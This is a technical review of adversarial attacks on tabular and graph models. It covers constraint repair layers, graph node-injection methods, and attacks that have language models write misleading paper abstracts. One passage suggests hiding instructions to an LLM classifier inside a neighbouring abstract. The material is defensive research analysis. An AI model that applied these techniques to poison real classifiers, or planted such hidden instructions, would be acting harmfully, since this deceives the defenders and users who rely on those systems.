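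Stoian, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2024), in *How Realistic Is Your Synthetic Data?*, measured how often ordinary tabular generators violate constraints. They tested five models on six datasets with up to 31 constraints each. On one dataset, every sample from a Wasserstein GAN (WGAN) was invalid, and on another, more than 95% of the samples from each of the five models were invalid. Later claims that tabular generators produce up to 100% unrealistic examples trace back to this study and describe its worst case. The study's results are also for synthetic records generated from random noise, not altered versions of existing ones.

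Even small errors can cause a high violation rate. One broken rule makes a sample invalid, so if a generator broke each of 31 independent rules 10% of the time, 96% of its samples would be invalid. Equality rules are even harder to satisfy, because a network that generates a total and its parts separately will almost never make them match exactly.

Stoian and colleagues add a constraint layer after the generator to enforce rules that are linear inequalities, with each equality treated as a pair of inequalities. The layer puts the fields in a fixed order and works out in advance what the rules on later fields imply for earlier ones. It then goes through the fields once, moving a value only if it falls outside the limits that remain once the earlier fields are set.

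In the loan form example, total debt must equal mortgage plus card debt and can't exceed 100,000 euros. A generator outputs a mortgage of 98,000, card debt of 10,000 and a total of 103,000. With the fields in that order, the layer first derives the implied rule that mortgage and card debt together can't exceed 100,000. It then keeps the mortgage at 98,000, cuts card debt to 2,000 and sets the total to 100,000. Clipping only the total to 100,000 would break the sum rule, because the original mortgage and card debt add up to 108,000.

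The order of the fields affects the result, much as the choice of fixed fields does with a solver. If card debt comes first, it stays at 10,000, the mortgage falls to 90,000 and the total is again 100,000. Stoian and colleagues prove that the output always satisfies the rules if the rules don't contradict each other, and that a record that already complies stays unchanged. If no rule is a strict inequality, every other valid record is farther from the generator's output in at least one field.

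The guarantee covers only the supplied rules, and it assumes continuous values. Rounding afterwards can break an equality. For example, debts of 1,000.4 and 2,000.4 euros add up to 3,000.8, but the three figures round to 1,000, 2,000 and 3,001.

*Deep Generative Models as an Adversarial Attack Strategy for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Stoian and colleagues, 2024) adapts four generators, WGAN, TableGAN, CTGAN and TVAE, to attack classifiers. Each takes an existing record as input instead of random noise. Its training loss adds a reward for fooling the target classifier and a penalty for changing the record to the generator's usual loss. The researchers tested each attacker without the constraint layer, with the layer repairing records only at generation time, and with the layer repairing them during training. In the last case, the classifier scores the repaired record, so the generator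 can learn changes that survive the repair.

Only the WGAN attacker raised error rates substantially. The table below shows its results against TabTransformer. Heloc contains credit applications and FSP contains measurements of faulty steel plates. Each figure is the percentage of records that the model misclassified and that also satisfied the rules and stayed within the distance limit. The paper gives this limit as 0.05 in one place and 0.5 in another. The "No attack" column gives the model's ordinary error rate.

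| Dataset | No attack | No layer | Layer at generation | Layer in training | MOEVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| URL | 9 | 59 | 60 | 60 | 85 |
| WiDS | 22 | 4 | 22 | 18 | 64 |
| Heloc | 28 | 33 | 73 | 95 | 100 |
| FSP | 35 | 25 | 45 | 54 | 74 |

The "No attack" column is a baseline, like the unperturbed reconstruction for a VAE. On WiDS, returning every record unchanged would have scored 22%, far more than the generator scored without the layer. The generator must have made many records break the rules or exceed the distance limit, including some that the model already misclassified. Adding the layer at generation brought the score back to 22%, which is no better than the model's error rate without an attack.

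Across four generators, three classifiers and four datasets, adding the layer at generation improved the score in 38 of 48 cases, and using it during training did so in 37. Neither option was consistently better. Against the classifier TorchRLN on Heloc, the WGAN attacker reached 93% with the layer at generation but only 46% with the layer in training. Dyrmishi and colleagues have no explanation for these differences. They also ordered the fields in the layer randomly, so a better order might change the results.

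The evolutionary attack MOEVA scored highest in 9 of the 12 combinations of dataset and classifier. On Heloc and FSP, the WGAN attacker came second and clearly beat the gradient attacks CPGD and CAPGD, whose scores barely exceeded the ordinary error rate in most cases. But the WGAN attacker had an advantage, because the comparison uses the best score of its three versions for each dataset and classifier.

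The layer adds little time once training is over. On WiDS, the WGAN attacker generated its records in 0.16 seconds with the layer and 0.10 seconds without it, but training took 24.5 minutes with it and 5.2 minutes without it. The single-pass approach is worthwhile when someone needs many adversarial records against one fixed model. In adversarial training, the target model keeps changing, so a generator trained against an earlier version may need retraining.

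## Numeric and binary features of injected nodes

An attacker who adds a node to a graph chooses all of the node's features. Because the node has no original record to stay close to, researchers instead limit the values its features may take, but the most common limit still allows many nodes that could not exist.

### One range for every feature

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability*, state the problem in its usual form. Let X be the feature matrix, with a row for each existing node and a column for each feature. The attacker adds a set of nodes V to a graph and chooses their edges and features to

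minimise L(f(G′)) subject to |V| ≤ Δ, 1 ≤ dᵤ ≤ b and min(X) ≤ Xᵤᵢ ≤ max(X),

where the last two limits apply to every new node u and every feature i. Here f is the trained model, G′ the graph after the injection, L a loss that falls as the model makes more mistakes, and dᵤ the number of edges of node u. The minimum and maximum are the smallest and largest entries in the whole matrix, so every feature has the same range.

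Suppose each account in a social network has two features: the share of its posts that contain a link, from 0 to 1, and its number of posts per day, from 0 to 40. An attack that limits both features to the shared range of 0 to 40 may inject an account in which 2,000% of posts contain a link.

Three alternatives are to limit each feature separately, to set separate limits for each class, and to limit the length of the whole vector. In the table below, ordinary accounts have link shares of 0 to 0.4 and 0 to 10 posts a day, while spam accounts have link shares of 0.5 to 1 and 15 to 40 posts a day. An injected account passes the class test if it fits either class.

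| Link share, posts per day | Shared range | Limits per feature | Limits per class | L2 norm up to 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 5 | allowed | rejected | rejected | allowed |
| −0.5, 5 | rejected | rejected | rejected | allowed |
| 0.9, 2 | allowed | allowed | rejected | allowed |
| 1, 40 | allowed | allowed | allowed | rejected |
| 0.3, 0 | allowed | allowed | allowed | allowed |

The norm limit does worst because it allows a negative share and rejects the fourth account, which is possible but has a feature vector of length 40.01. The class limits are the strictest, and they reject the third account, which is unusual but possible. The last account passes every test even though it is impossible, since an account with no posts can't have links in 30% of them.

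The width of the range affects how much damage an attack can do. If a target and its three neighbours all have a link share of 0.1, adding a neighbour with a share of 1 raises the average of the five to 0.28. An invalid share of 40 would raise it to about 8.

Min-max scaling each feature separately would solve this problem, because every feature would then range from 0 to 1. Other kinds of scaling leave features with unequal ranges, and a single extreme entry can widen the range for every feature.

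### Where the rule comes from

The rule goes back to KDD Cup 2020, a data-mining competition. According to *TDGIA* (Zou, Zheng and colleagues, 2021), entrants could add up to 500 nodes to a citation network of more than 600,000 papers, without access to the target model. *Graph Robustness Benchmark* (Zheng, Zou and colleagues, 2021) adopted what it calls the competition's "heuristic setting", which limits nodes and edges and sets one range for all features. Chen and colleagues use the benchmark's threat model, and later attacks follow both.

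Zou and colleagues limit the norm of the injected features in their problem statement, but their experiments limit the features to a range instead. For the competition data, this range was −1 to 1, narrower than the data's actual range of −1.74 to 1.63.

The benchmark's Flickr dataset shows how wide a shared range can be. Its 500 features have entries from −0.90 to 269.96. To bring datasets onto a similar scale, Zheng and colleagues standardise the features and apply

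s = (2/π) · arctan((x − μ)/σ),

which compresses the Flickr range to between −0.47 and 1.00. The printed figures fit a mean μ near 0 and a standard deviation σ near 1. On that basis, a raw value of 20 becomes 0.968 and one of 270 becomes 0.998, so a step of 0.03 near the top of the scale can multiply the raw value by more than 13. An encoded value of exactly 1 has no finite inverse at all.

Some researchers leave the features unrestricted. *Node-aware Bi-smoothing* (2023), which develops a defence with a mathematical guarantee, lets injected nodes have arbitrary features. This is sensible because the guarantee then covers every vector that a real object can produce. *Navigating the Black Box* (2025) injects nodes that carry text and limits only their number and edges.

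### Choosing the features

**Gradients.** TDGIA first chooses the edges, favouring targets with few neighbours because a new neighbour has more influence on them. It then adjusts the new nodes' features by gradient descent on a surrogate model, minimising the average over all targets of

max(r + ln p, 0)²,

where p is the probability that the surrogate gives to the target's label and r is a constant. Minimising ln p directly would be unstable, because its slope, 1/p, becomes enormous once a target is badly misclassified. With r = 2, a target stops affecting the search when p falls below e⁻², or about 0.14.

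To keep features within their range, TDGIA uses both clipping and a smooth alternative:

(max + min)/2 + (max − min)/2 · sin(x).

With limits of −1 and 1, the mapping is sin(x). If the search reaches x = 1.2, clipping returns 1 with a slope of zero, so the feature can get stuck there. The sine returns 0.93 with a slope of 0.36, so the search can continue.

Zou and colleagues tested TDGIA against the 12 best defences from KDD Cup, injecting 500 nodes to attack 50,000 papers. Average accuracy, weighted towards the stronger defences, fell from 68.57% to 60.49%, compared with 64.87% under the best attack submitted to the competition. Much of TDGIA's advantage came from its choice of edges, which almost doubled the fall in accuracy. The method doesn't check whether a paper could have the resulting features.

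*GANI* (Fang, Wen and colleagues, 2022) criticises earlier attacks for producing features of the wrong type or range. One of them adds Gaussian noise to the average features of all nodes, and this noise can dominate the result when most features of a real node are zero.

GANI picks a class at random for each new node and finds the features that are most often non-zero in that class. It keeps as many of these as an average node has non-zero features and sets the rest to zero. Each chosen feature gets the average of its non-zero values in the class. If three nodes in the class have values of 0, 2 and 4 for a feature, the new node gets 3. For binary features, the average is always 1.

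This method keeps every chosen feature between the lowest and highest non-zero values in its class, but the combination of features can still be impossible. Suppose half the papers in a class contain "protein" and "enzyme", and the other half contain "galaxy" and "orbit". A new paper could get all four words, although no real paper has them together. Averaging can also turn whole numbers into fractions, such as 1 and 2 into 1.5. Without added randomness, all new nodes assigned to the same class have identical features, which a defender could easily notice.

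*Query-Based and Unnoticeable Graph Injection Attack from Neighborhood Perspective* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents QUGIA, an attack that gives each injected node a copy of the target node's features. It then moves a fixed number K of those features to their graph-wide minimum or maximum, whichever is further away. To choose which features to change, it queries the target model with different sets of K features, keeps a set if it lowers the loss, and gradually learns which features matter most. It doesn't need gradients or a surrogate model.

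The copy starts out realistic, but the changes set features to the most extreme values in the shared range. In the social network, a copy of an account with a link share of 0.2 and 5 posts a day could end up with a link share of 40. Separate limits for each feature would cap the link share at 1 without changing the rest of the method. Binary features don't have this problem, because moving to the opposite limit only switches the value between 0 and 1.

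**Relaxed sampling.** TIRBA, which Lan and Yuan (2026), in *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks*, introduce, trains a network to generate features and edges, with a reward for increasing the target model's loss. The network outputs a vector z with one number per feature. TIRBA adds α · C, where C is the average feature vector of the class that the model considers second most likely for the target and α is a weight. It then adds random noise g and computes

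X = sigmoid((z + α · C + g)/τ).

The sigmoid maps each number to a value between 0 and 1. As with Gumbel-softmax, a lower temperature τ pushes the values closer to 0 or 1, but they never reach either exactly, and the method as described has no final rounding step. So when a binary feature records, for example, whether a word occurs in an abstract, no text matches the output.

The relaxation also weakens the limit on non-zero features. Lan and Yuan define this limit as a count but enforce it through a penalty on the sum. If all 1,433 features of a paper in the Cora citation network were 0.01, their sum would be 14.3, so they would incur no penalty under a limit of 20. Rounding to the nearest whole number would then set them all to zero.

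With one injected node and one edge per target, TIRBA raised the misclassification rate of a graph convolutional network (GCN), a standard graph model, from 19.8% to 63.8% on the Cora citation network. A randomly generated node raised it only to 23.7%. On PubMed, another citation network, TIRBA raised the rate from 23.7% to 88.8%, but a random node raised it to 62.8%, so much of the increase on PubMed doesn't depend on TIRBA's choice of features.

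### Binary features and words that occur together

When features record which words a paper contains, the smallest change is a bit flip, which adds or removes one word. The shared range from 0 to 1 is correct for every feature, but it doesn't restrict how many words a paper contains or which ones. A sparsity limit like GANI's controls the number, but a paper whose words come from unrelated fields would still satisfy it.

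*Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (2018), which introduced the attack Nettack, tests the choice of words. Modelling the full joint distribution of many correlated binary features is intractable, so Nettack uses a simpler check based on pairs. It builds a network of words and connects two words if they occur together in at least one paper. Let S be the set of words originally in the paper, dⱼ the number of words connected to word j, and Eᵢⱼ equal to 1 if words i and j are connected and 0 otherwise. Nettack may add word i if

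(1/|S|) · Σ Eᵢⱼ/dⱼ

is at least a threshold σ, where the sum runs over all words j in S. This is the probability of reaching word i by picking a random word from the paper and moving to a random word connected to it.

Suppose an abstract contains "neuron", which is connected to 4 other words, and "result", which is connected to 100. If "synapse" is connected to both, its probability is (1/4 + 1/100)/2 = 0.13. If "mortgage" is connected only to "result", its probability is (0 + 1/100)/2 = 0.005. A threshold of 0.05 accepts "synapse" and rejects "mortgage". Common words like "result" add little to the probability because they are connected to so many other words.

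Nettack always allows an attack to remove words, since this creates no new word pairs. An attack could therefore remove every word and still pass the test, although an empty abstract would look strange. The test also compares each added word only with the original ones, so two added words may never have occurred together in any paper.

Nettack was designed for changes to existing nodes, and its test starts from a node's original words. An injected node has no original words, so the test needs another starting set, which QUGIA's copy of the target node could provide.

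### Homophily and the Harmonious Adversarial Objective

Linked nodes tend to resemble each other, a property called homophily. For instance, papers mostly cite papers on similar subjects. In the four citation datasets that Fang and colleagues examined, an average of 87% to 91% of a paper's neighbours shared its label.

Chen and colleagues measure homophily from features, because an attacker may not know the labels. The homophily of node u is

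hᵤ = sim(rᵤ, Xᵤ), where rᵤ = Σ Xⱼ/√(dⱼdᵤ).

The sum runs over the neighbours j of u, and sim is typically cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.

Injection attacks tend to damage homophily. For a simplified GNN without non-linear functions, Chen and colleagues prove that an injection attack with the same or a smaller budget can do at least as much harm as an attack that modifies the graph. Where the modification attack adds an edge between nodes u and v, the injection attack can instead link both to a new node w whose features have the same effect on u. It can then adjust w's features to do more damage, but if it uses PGD, each step makes w less similar to u or leaves their similarity unchanged.

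Defences such as the widely used GNNGuard can exploit this by cutting edges between dissimilar nodes. If a target has features (1, 0) and an injected neighbour has (−1, 1), their cosine similarity is −0.71, so a defence that cuts edges with negative similarity would remove the link. The injected node would then have no influence on the target.

Chen and colleagues' Harmonious Adversarial Objective (HAO) adds homophily to the attack's loss. The attacker minimises

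L(f(G′)) − λ · (1/|V|) · Σ hᵤ,

where the sum runs over the injected nodes V and λ sets the importance of homophily. In the example, the attack might settle for features of (0.5, 1), which do less damage but have a similarity of 0.45 to the target and keep the edge.

HAO doesn't make the features valid. Cosine similarity ignores length, so multiplying every feature by the same positive number leaves it unchanged. An account with a link share of 1.6 and 40 posts a day has a similarity of exactly 1 to an account with a share of 0.2 and 5 posts. The first account's values also fit the shared range of 0 to 40, but a link share of 1.6 would mean that 160% of its posts contain a link. Fang and colleagues object that HAO can preserve homophily while giving new nodes features of the wrong type or range.

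### Success with and without edge-cutting defences

The table below shows the accuracy of the best edge-cutting defence on each dataset when Chen and colleagues attacked it with TDGIA. The last column gives the accuracy of a plain neural network that ignores edges, so injected nodes can't affect it. Computers is a network of products that customers buy together, and arXiv is a citation network.

| Dataset | No attack | TDGIA | TDGIA with HAO | Network without edges |
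|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 85.7% | 83.4% | 57.0% | 61.8% |
| Citeseer | 74.9% | 74.8% | 60.9% | 65.6% |
| Computers | 93.2% | 88.3% | 74.8% | 84.1% |
| arXiv | 70.8% | 64.5% | 49.4% | 52.5% |

Without HAO, TDGIA had almost no effect on Citeseer. With HAO, every defence did worse than the network without edges, so using the graph was a disadvantage. The strongest models in the study, which also used techniques such as adversarial training, were more robust. On Cora, the best of them kept 79.5% accuracy under TDGIA with HAO.

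HAO makes attacks weaker against models without defences. Adding it to TDGIA lowered accuracy by only a further 1.6 percentage points on Cora and 0.2 on arXiv, averaged over edge-cutting defences and other models.

Liu and colleagues report results for the two kinds of model separately. The following scores are averages over three ordinary models and three edge-cutting ones, with 5% as many injected nodes as original nodes. Lower scores mean a more successful attack.

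| Attack | Cora, ordinary | Cora, edge-cutting | arXiv, ordinary | arXiv, edge-cutting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TDGIA | 0.899 | 0.984 | 0.900 | 0.989 |
| TDGIA with HAO | 0.929 | 0.909 | 0.934 | 0.909 |
| QUGIA | 0.815 | 0.818 | 0.778 | 0.765 |

These scores, which Liu and colleagues call accuracy, are probably the share of original predictions that the attack leaves unchanged. Some are as high as 1.000 on a version of Citeseer where Chen and colleagues' best model reached about 76% accuracy without any attack.

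QUGIA did about equally well against both kinds of model. Starting from the target's features keeps the new node similar to the target, so the attack doesn't need a separate homophily term. However, QUGIA also chooses edges differently from TDGIA and can query the target model, so we can't tell from the comparison how much of its success comes from the features.

Cutting dissimilar edges can also protect against attacks on existing nodes and edges. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nettack, limited to one change, made a GCN misclassify 29.6% of targets on Cora, compared with 6.8% for GNNGuard. The targets deliberately included nodes with many neighbours, which are harder to attack and which earlier evaluations had often underrepresented.

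### When no account, paper or transaction fits

*JANUS* (2025) criticises scaling features to a preset range as a heuristic. It instead minimises the optimal transport distance between injected and real features, which measures how far one distribution must be moved to match the other. This encourages realistic combinations of values, but a vector close to real ones can still be impossible, for example if a binary feature has a fractional value.

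Copied features often give a new account a history it can't have. Suppose an attacker copies the features of a six-year-old account with 300 connections. The copied values are plausible and highly similar to the target, but a newly created account is zero days old. If the attack allows each new node only 20 edges, the count of 300 connections also contradicts the graph.

A paper's binary vector specifies which words are absent as well as which are present. To match a vector with 20 ones out of 1,433 entries, the text must contain those 20 words and none of the other 1,413. A list of the 20 words would match, but a readable abstract might need some of the excluded words. When the features come from a learned text embedding, even finding a suitable list of words requires a search.

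In a payment network, derived features again limit the attacker. If a card's earlier payments averaged 50 euros, the attacker can't simply set that average to 500 in the card's next transaction to match similar transactions.

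## From node embeddings back to text

When the nodes of a graph are papers, products or posts, the model usually works on an embedding of each node's text. The defender's system computes this embedding after someone submits the text, so an attacker can upload a paper but not its embedding. The attacker also often doesn't know which text encoder the defender uses.

*Intruding with Words* (Lei, Hu and colleagues, 2024) tests three ways of producing texts that mislead the model: inverting an embedding, asking a language model for a disruptive abstract, and turning a list of required words into an abstract. The attacks target the citation networks Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed. The attacker knows the graph and every label except those of the test papers, but not the defender's model. On Cora, which has 2,708 papers, the attacker adds 60 more, each with up to 20 links.

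The defender encodes text either as a word-presence vector or with GTR, a pretrained network that turns a text into an embedding with norm 1. The word-presence vector has 500 entries, each indicating whether the text contains a particular frequent word, excluding stop words such as "the".

A paper's abstract field accepts almost any string, so type and range constraints are rarely a problem. It is harder to write text whose embedding is close to the intended vector and that also passes for a real paper.

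### Inverting an embedding with Vec2Text

The first method searches for harmful GTR embeddings and then converts them into text:

1. A gradient step moves each injected node's embedding in a direction that increases the model's errors.
2. The attack divides the embedding by its length, which projects it onto the unit sphere, where all GTR embeddings lie. For example, if a step leads to (0.9, 0.7), which has a length of 1.14, the projection returns (0.79, 0.61). Steps 1 and 2 repeat up to 500 times.
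3. Vec2Text, an inversion method that Morris and colleagues published in 2023, produces a first draft of a text from the final embedding.
4. It encodes the draft, compares the result with the intended embedding, and revises the text to reduce the difference. Lei and colleagues used 20 rounds of this correction.

Vec2Text works well on embeddings of ordinary text. Lei and colleagues cite a recovery rate of 66% for examples that average 16 tokens (words or pieces of words). But an adversarial embedding may have no readable text near it, because the projection only gives it the right length, and embeddings of readable text occupy a small part of the sphere. A more elaborate search along the sphere's surface had no clear advantage.

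The researchers also tried to bring the embeddings closer to those of real papers by adding the Harmonious Adversarial Objective, which rewards similarity between an injected node and its neighbours. The table below shows the accuracy of a GCN. The ranges cover five attacks that differ mainly in how they choose edges. The cosine similarities compare the intended embeddings with those of the finished texts.

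| Dataset | No attack | Best attack on embeddings | Inverted text | Cosine | Inverted text, with homophily term | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 87.19% | 31.14% | 71.4–76.7% | 0.14 | 65.7–74.6% | 0.67 |
| CiteSeer | 75.93% | 21.45% | 66.2–69.7% | 0.11 | 64.8–71.9% | 0.56 |
| PubMed | 87.91% | 38.32% | 59.0–69.8% | 0.06 | 58.6–76.2% | 0.59 |

On Cora, the best attack on embeddings lowered accuracy by 56 percentage points, but the best inverted text lowered it by less than 22. Without the homophily term, the intended and recovered embeddings have a cosine similarity of 0.14, so they are about 82 degrees apart and nearly unrelated. Adding the term reduces the angle to about 48 degrees.

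The PubMed results suggest that much of the remaining damage comes from linking enough garbled text to real papers, rather than from the intended embeddings. Without the homophily term, the finished texts had almost nothing in common with their targets, yet accuracy still fell to 59.0%. With the term, their cosine similarity to the targets was ten times higher, but the best result was almost the same.

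A stronger homophily term makes the intended embedding easier to invert but less harmful. In one attack on CiteSeer, tripling the term's weight reduced accuracy from 65.1% to 60.8%, but multiplying the original weight by five raised accuracy to 73.0%.

None of the texts would fool a reader. One describes an album's liner notes and breaks off after "some relayed that the 'bumpy' fluid". With the homophily term, the texts use more computer science vocabulary, but one still contains "Proplective information with no associativity at all". The texts are also fragments of at most 32 tokens, while the average Cora text has 133 words.

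Lei and colleagues measured readability by perplexity under GPT-2, a language model. Perplexity is low when the model predicts each next token well. Genuine Cora texts averaged 110, while inverted texts averaged 624, or 547 with the homophily term.

Like the tabular decoders, Vec2Text produces an output for any vector, even one unlike the embedding of any real record. An attacker who has the defender's encoder can at least re-encode the text and measure how far its embedding is from the target vector.

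### Asking a language model for a disruptive abstract

The second method skips the target vector. GPT-3.5 writes the abstracts, and the attack then decides which papers to link them to. Lei and colleagues tried three prompts:

- One includes texts from the neighbourhood and asks for a paper unlike them that still belongs to one of the network's subjects.
- One asks for an unrelated subject, which produced a paper about martial arts in Japanese history for a network of machine-learning papers.
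- One asks for a paper that could belong to every subject at once.

The abstracts read smoothly but did little to lower the model's accuracy. At their most effective, they left accuracy at 80.8% on Cora, 70.8% on CiteSeer and 75.4% on PubMed. Inverted text lowered it to 65.7% on Cora. The attack never uses the model's gradients to improve the text, so it has to rely on a general idea of what might confuse a graph model.

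These abstracts had an average perplexity of 14 to 21 on Cora, compared with 110 for genuine texts. Low perplexity therefore doesn't make a text typical of the dataset, and a defender could look for unusually predictable abstracts.

### Turning a list of words into an abstract

The third method, WTGIA, uses word-presence vectors, which give the inverse mapping an exact list of words to include and to avoid.

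The attack starts with a vector of zeros for each new paper. It computes how the loss would change with each entry, adds the most harmful words, and repeats this until every paper has used up its word budget. On Cora, the default budget is the average number of words in a paper, about 30, or 6% of the vocabulary.

Lei and colleagues considered banning pairs of words that never occur together in a real paper. They found that with 500 frequent words, about 97% of possible pairs on Cora occur together in at least one paper, so the rule would exclude almost nothing.

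A language model then writes a title and abstract using the 30 specified words, within a length limit. It cannot use the other 470 vocabulary words, but it can use stop words and any word outside the vocabulary, which makes a readable abstract possible.

Lei and colleagues give GPT-3.5 only the specified words, because a list of 470 prohibited ones would be hard to follow. For Llama 3, whose outputs the attacker can control directly, they also mask prohibited words during generation. A language model assigns each possible next token a number called a logit, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The printed formula multiplies the logits of prohibited tokens by 0 and leaves the others unchanged.

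Multiplying a prohibited token's logit by 0 doesn't exclude the token, because a logit of 0 is not a probability of 0. Suppose a prohibited token has a logit of 2 and the only permitted tokens have logits of −1 and −3. After the multiplication, the logits are 0, −1 and −3, and the prohibited token is still the most likely, with a probability of about 71%. Excluding it requires a logit of minus infinity. The formula picks the token with the highest probability, so it avoids prohibited tokens whenever a permitted one has a positive logit. In the experiments, Llama with masking generally produced stronger attacks than Llama without it, so the masking had some effect whether or not the code follows the printed formula.

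After each draft, the program calculates the use rate, which is the share of specified words in the draft, and prompts the language model to add the missing words. After three rounds, it keeps the draft with the highest use rate.

The use rate ignores prohibited words. If an abstract contains 27 of its 30 specified words and 10 prohibited ones, its use rate is 90%, but its vector differs from the target in 13 entries and their cosine similarity is 0.81. Counting the differing entries would be a better test of the conversion.

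The next table shows what happened on Cora when GPT-3.5 had to include more words. The accuracies are averages over five attacks on a GCN, which scored 86.48% without an attack. The number of words used is the budget multiplied by the use rate.

| Specified words | Use rate | Words used | Accuracy with target vectors | Accuracy with finished texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 30 | 84.3% | 25 | 46.5% | 47.7% |
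| 50 | 80.8% | 40 | 40.3% | 43.3% |
| 75 | 66.5% | 50 | 37.2% | 44.5% |
| 100 | 52.7% | 53 | 36.7% | 47.1% |

At the default budget, the conversion to text weakens the attack by only about one percentage point. Larger budgets make the target vectors more harmful, but the number of specified words that fit into an abstract levels off at around 50. Beyond that, the language model leaves out words regardless of how much they matter to the attack, and the finished texts become less harmful. No paper in Cora contains more than 17% of the vocabulary, or 85 words, so a budget of 100 requires an abstract with more vocabulary words than any real one in the dataset.

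Requiring the abstract to fit one of the network's subjects made it more natural but usually weakened the attack. With 100 specified words, the requirement raised average accuracy under attack from GPT-3.5's texts from 47.1% to 52.0%. On PubMed, GPT-3.5 failed to produce meaningful text with this requirement once the budget reached 15% of the vocabulary.

### How many harmful words a similarity limit allows

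Lei and colleagues also prove how many harmful words an injected paper can contain while staying similar to its target. Suppose the target contains k vocabulary words. The injected paper contains a of those words and b others, with at most m in total, and its cosine similarity to the target must be at least c:

a / √(k(a + b)) ≥ c.

Let n = a + b. The condition means that a must be at least c√(kn), so b can be at most n − c√(kn). Once this expression is positive, it grows with n, so the attacker should use all m words. The largest possible number of other words is therefore

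b = ⌊m − c√(mk)⌋,

or zero if the result is negative. The brackets mean rounding down.

With m = k = 25 and c = 0.1, the formula gives 25 − 2.5 = 22.5, so b = 22. Three shared words are enough because they give a similarity of 3/25 = 0.12, while two give only 0.08. Raising c to 0.5 would reduce b to 12. The theorem requires the similarity to be strictly greater than c, but the proof allows it to equal c, so b can be one word too high when c√(mk) is a whole number.

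The theorem assumes every word outside the target is equally harmful. Lei and colleagues acknowledge that some of these words do no harm and that each additional word eventually has less effect.

It also considers only one target, while an injected paper on Cora can link to 20 and needs words in common with all of them. That may help explain why EGNNGuard, which cuts edges with a similarity below 0.1, kept an average accuracy of 80.2% against WTGIA on Cora, compared with 47.1% for the undefended GCN. Reducing EGNNGuard's accuracy by 10 points required target vectors with about as many words as the densest papers in the dataset.

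On PubMed, the texts did more damage to EGNNGuard than the vectors they came from did. Its average accuracy was 81.7% under the target vectors but 63.8% under the finished texts. The conversion must have had side effects that helped the attacker. Stray vocabulary words may have made the abstracts more similar to genuine papers, so that the defence kept their edges.

### When the defender uses another encoder

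In the results so far, the attacker and defender encode text in the same way. Lei and colleagues also tested the finished WTGIA abstracts on a GCN that uses GTR embeddings. Under one attack on Cora, accuracy was 48.32% with word-presence vectors and 78.15% with GTR. The table below gives averages over five attacks, with the texts written by Llama 3.

| Dataset | Word presence, no attack | Word presence, attacked | GTR, no attack | GTR, attacked |
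|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 86.5% | 47.1% | 87.2% | 79.2% |
| CiteSeer | 75.9% | 49.0% | 75.9% | 68.7% |
| PubMed | 86.4% | 45.6% | 87.9% | 66.9% |

On Cora and CiteSeer, changing the encoder removed roughly three quarters or more of the damage, but PubMed remained much more vulnerable. An attack's success with one encoder didn't predict its success with the other. On Cora, the strongest attack with word presence cut accuracy to 35.3%, but the same attack was the weakest with GTR, leaving accuracy at 83.8%.

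Inverted text transfers even less. Texts that reduced accuracy on Cora to 65.7% with GTR left it at about 85% with word presence, probably because most of their strange words are outside the vocabulary, which leaves the vectors nearly empty. Accuracy was also about 85% with SBERT, another pretrained network, so the difference between word lists and learned embeddings isn't the only cause. The WTGIA texts lowered accuracy with SBERT slightly more, to 80.4%.

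Lei and colleagues write that WTGIA transfers well to GTR on two larger networks. This holds for a citation network of 169,343 papers, where the strongest attack with GPT-3.5's texts reduced accuracy from 72.36% to 64.95% by adding less than 1% more nodes. The claim is less convincing for the social network Reddit, where one attack with Llama's texts reduced a GTR model's accuracy only from 68.3% to 66.9%.

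Keeping the encoder secret or changing it can therefore help a defender considerably. An attacker could respond by choosing texts that work against several encoders, but these experiments don't test that.

### Language models as classifiers

The defender can also classify papers with a language model instead of a graph model. The prompt contains the target paper's text, the list of subjects and, optionally, the texts of some neighbours. Lei and colleagues tested this defence against the strongest version of WTGIA on each dataset. The next table shows accuracy with no labelled examples in the prompt.

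| Dataset | With neighbours, no attack | Without neighbours | With neighbours, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 78.6% | 67.9% | 74.8% |
| CiteSeer | 69.2% | 59.5% | 67.7% |
| PubMed | 89.8% | 89.8% | 89.3% |

The attack reduced the language model's performance by less than 4 percentage points on every dataset. When the prompt included labelled examples, the drop was larger, but at most 7 points.

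If the prompt leaves out the neighbours, injected papers can't affect the prediction, so the accuracy in the third column holds however strong the injection attack becomes. Compared with an unattacked GCN, this fallback loses no accuracy on PubMed but about 19 points on Cora.

The attack results are less conclusive than the fallback, because WTGIA selects words to mislead a graph model. An attacker who expected a language model could, for instance, hide instructions to the classifier in the abstract of a neighbouring paper. The experiment doesn't include such an attack.

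### ATAG-LLM: writing first and measuring afterwards

ATAG-LLM, the attack in *Navigating the Black Box*, selects from candidate texts instead of inverting a target vector. A language model writes several candidates, an encoder embeds each one, and the attack keeps the text that is least similar to the target and its surroundings. Because the candidates are already texts, nothing is lost by converting an embedding back to text.

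The similarity score is

(1 − λ) · c(o, a) + λ · Σ wᵢ c(i, a),

where c is cosine similarity, o the target node, a the injected node and i a node near the target. The weights wᵢ reflect how much each nearby node matters to the prediction, and λ is 0.1. If a candidate has a similarity of 0.4 to the target and a weighted similarity of 0.6 to the nodes around it, its score is 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.42.

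GPT-4o mini writes the candidates from three prompts. The first instructs the model to write a text unlike the target's. The second adds examples to imitate, taken from existing texts with low similarity scores, and examples to avoid. The third instructs the model to write a text that combines the meaning and keywords of the examples to imitate. All three require a text on the dataset's general topic and in one of its categories. Two rounds with each prompt give six candidates per injected node.

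The method is described as a strict black-box attack, but it still needs weights from a surrogate, a small GCN that the attacker trains with 10% of the test labels.

The experiments used two networks of Amazon products, with edges between items that people often buy or view together. Books-History has descriptions averaging 228 words, and Fitness-small has titles averaging 22 words. The table below shows the attack success rate on nodes that the model originally classified correctly, with 20 injected nodes per target. The "Unguided text" column gives results for text that a language model wrote on the general topic without any scoring.

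| Model and dataset | TDGIA | WTGIA | Unguided text | ATAG-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, Books-History | 42.7% | 20.0% | 36.7% | 36.2% |
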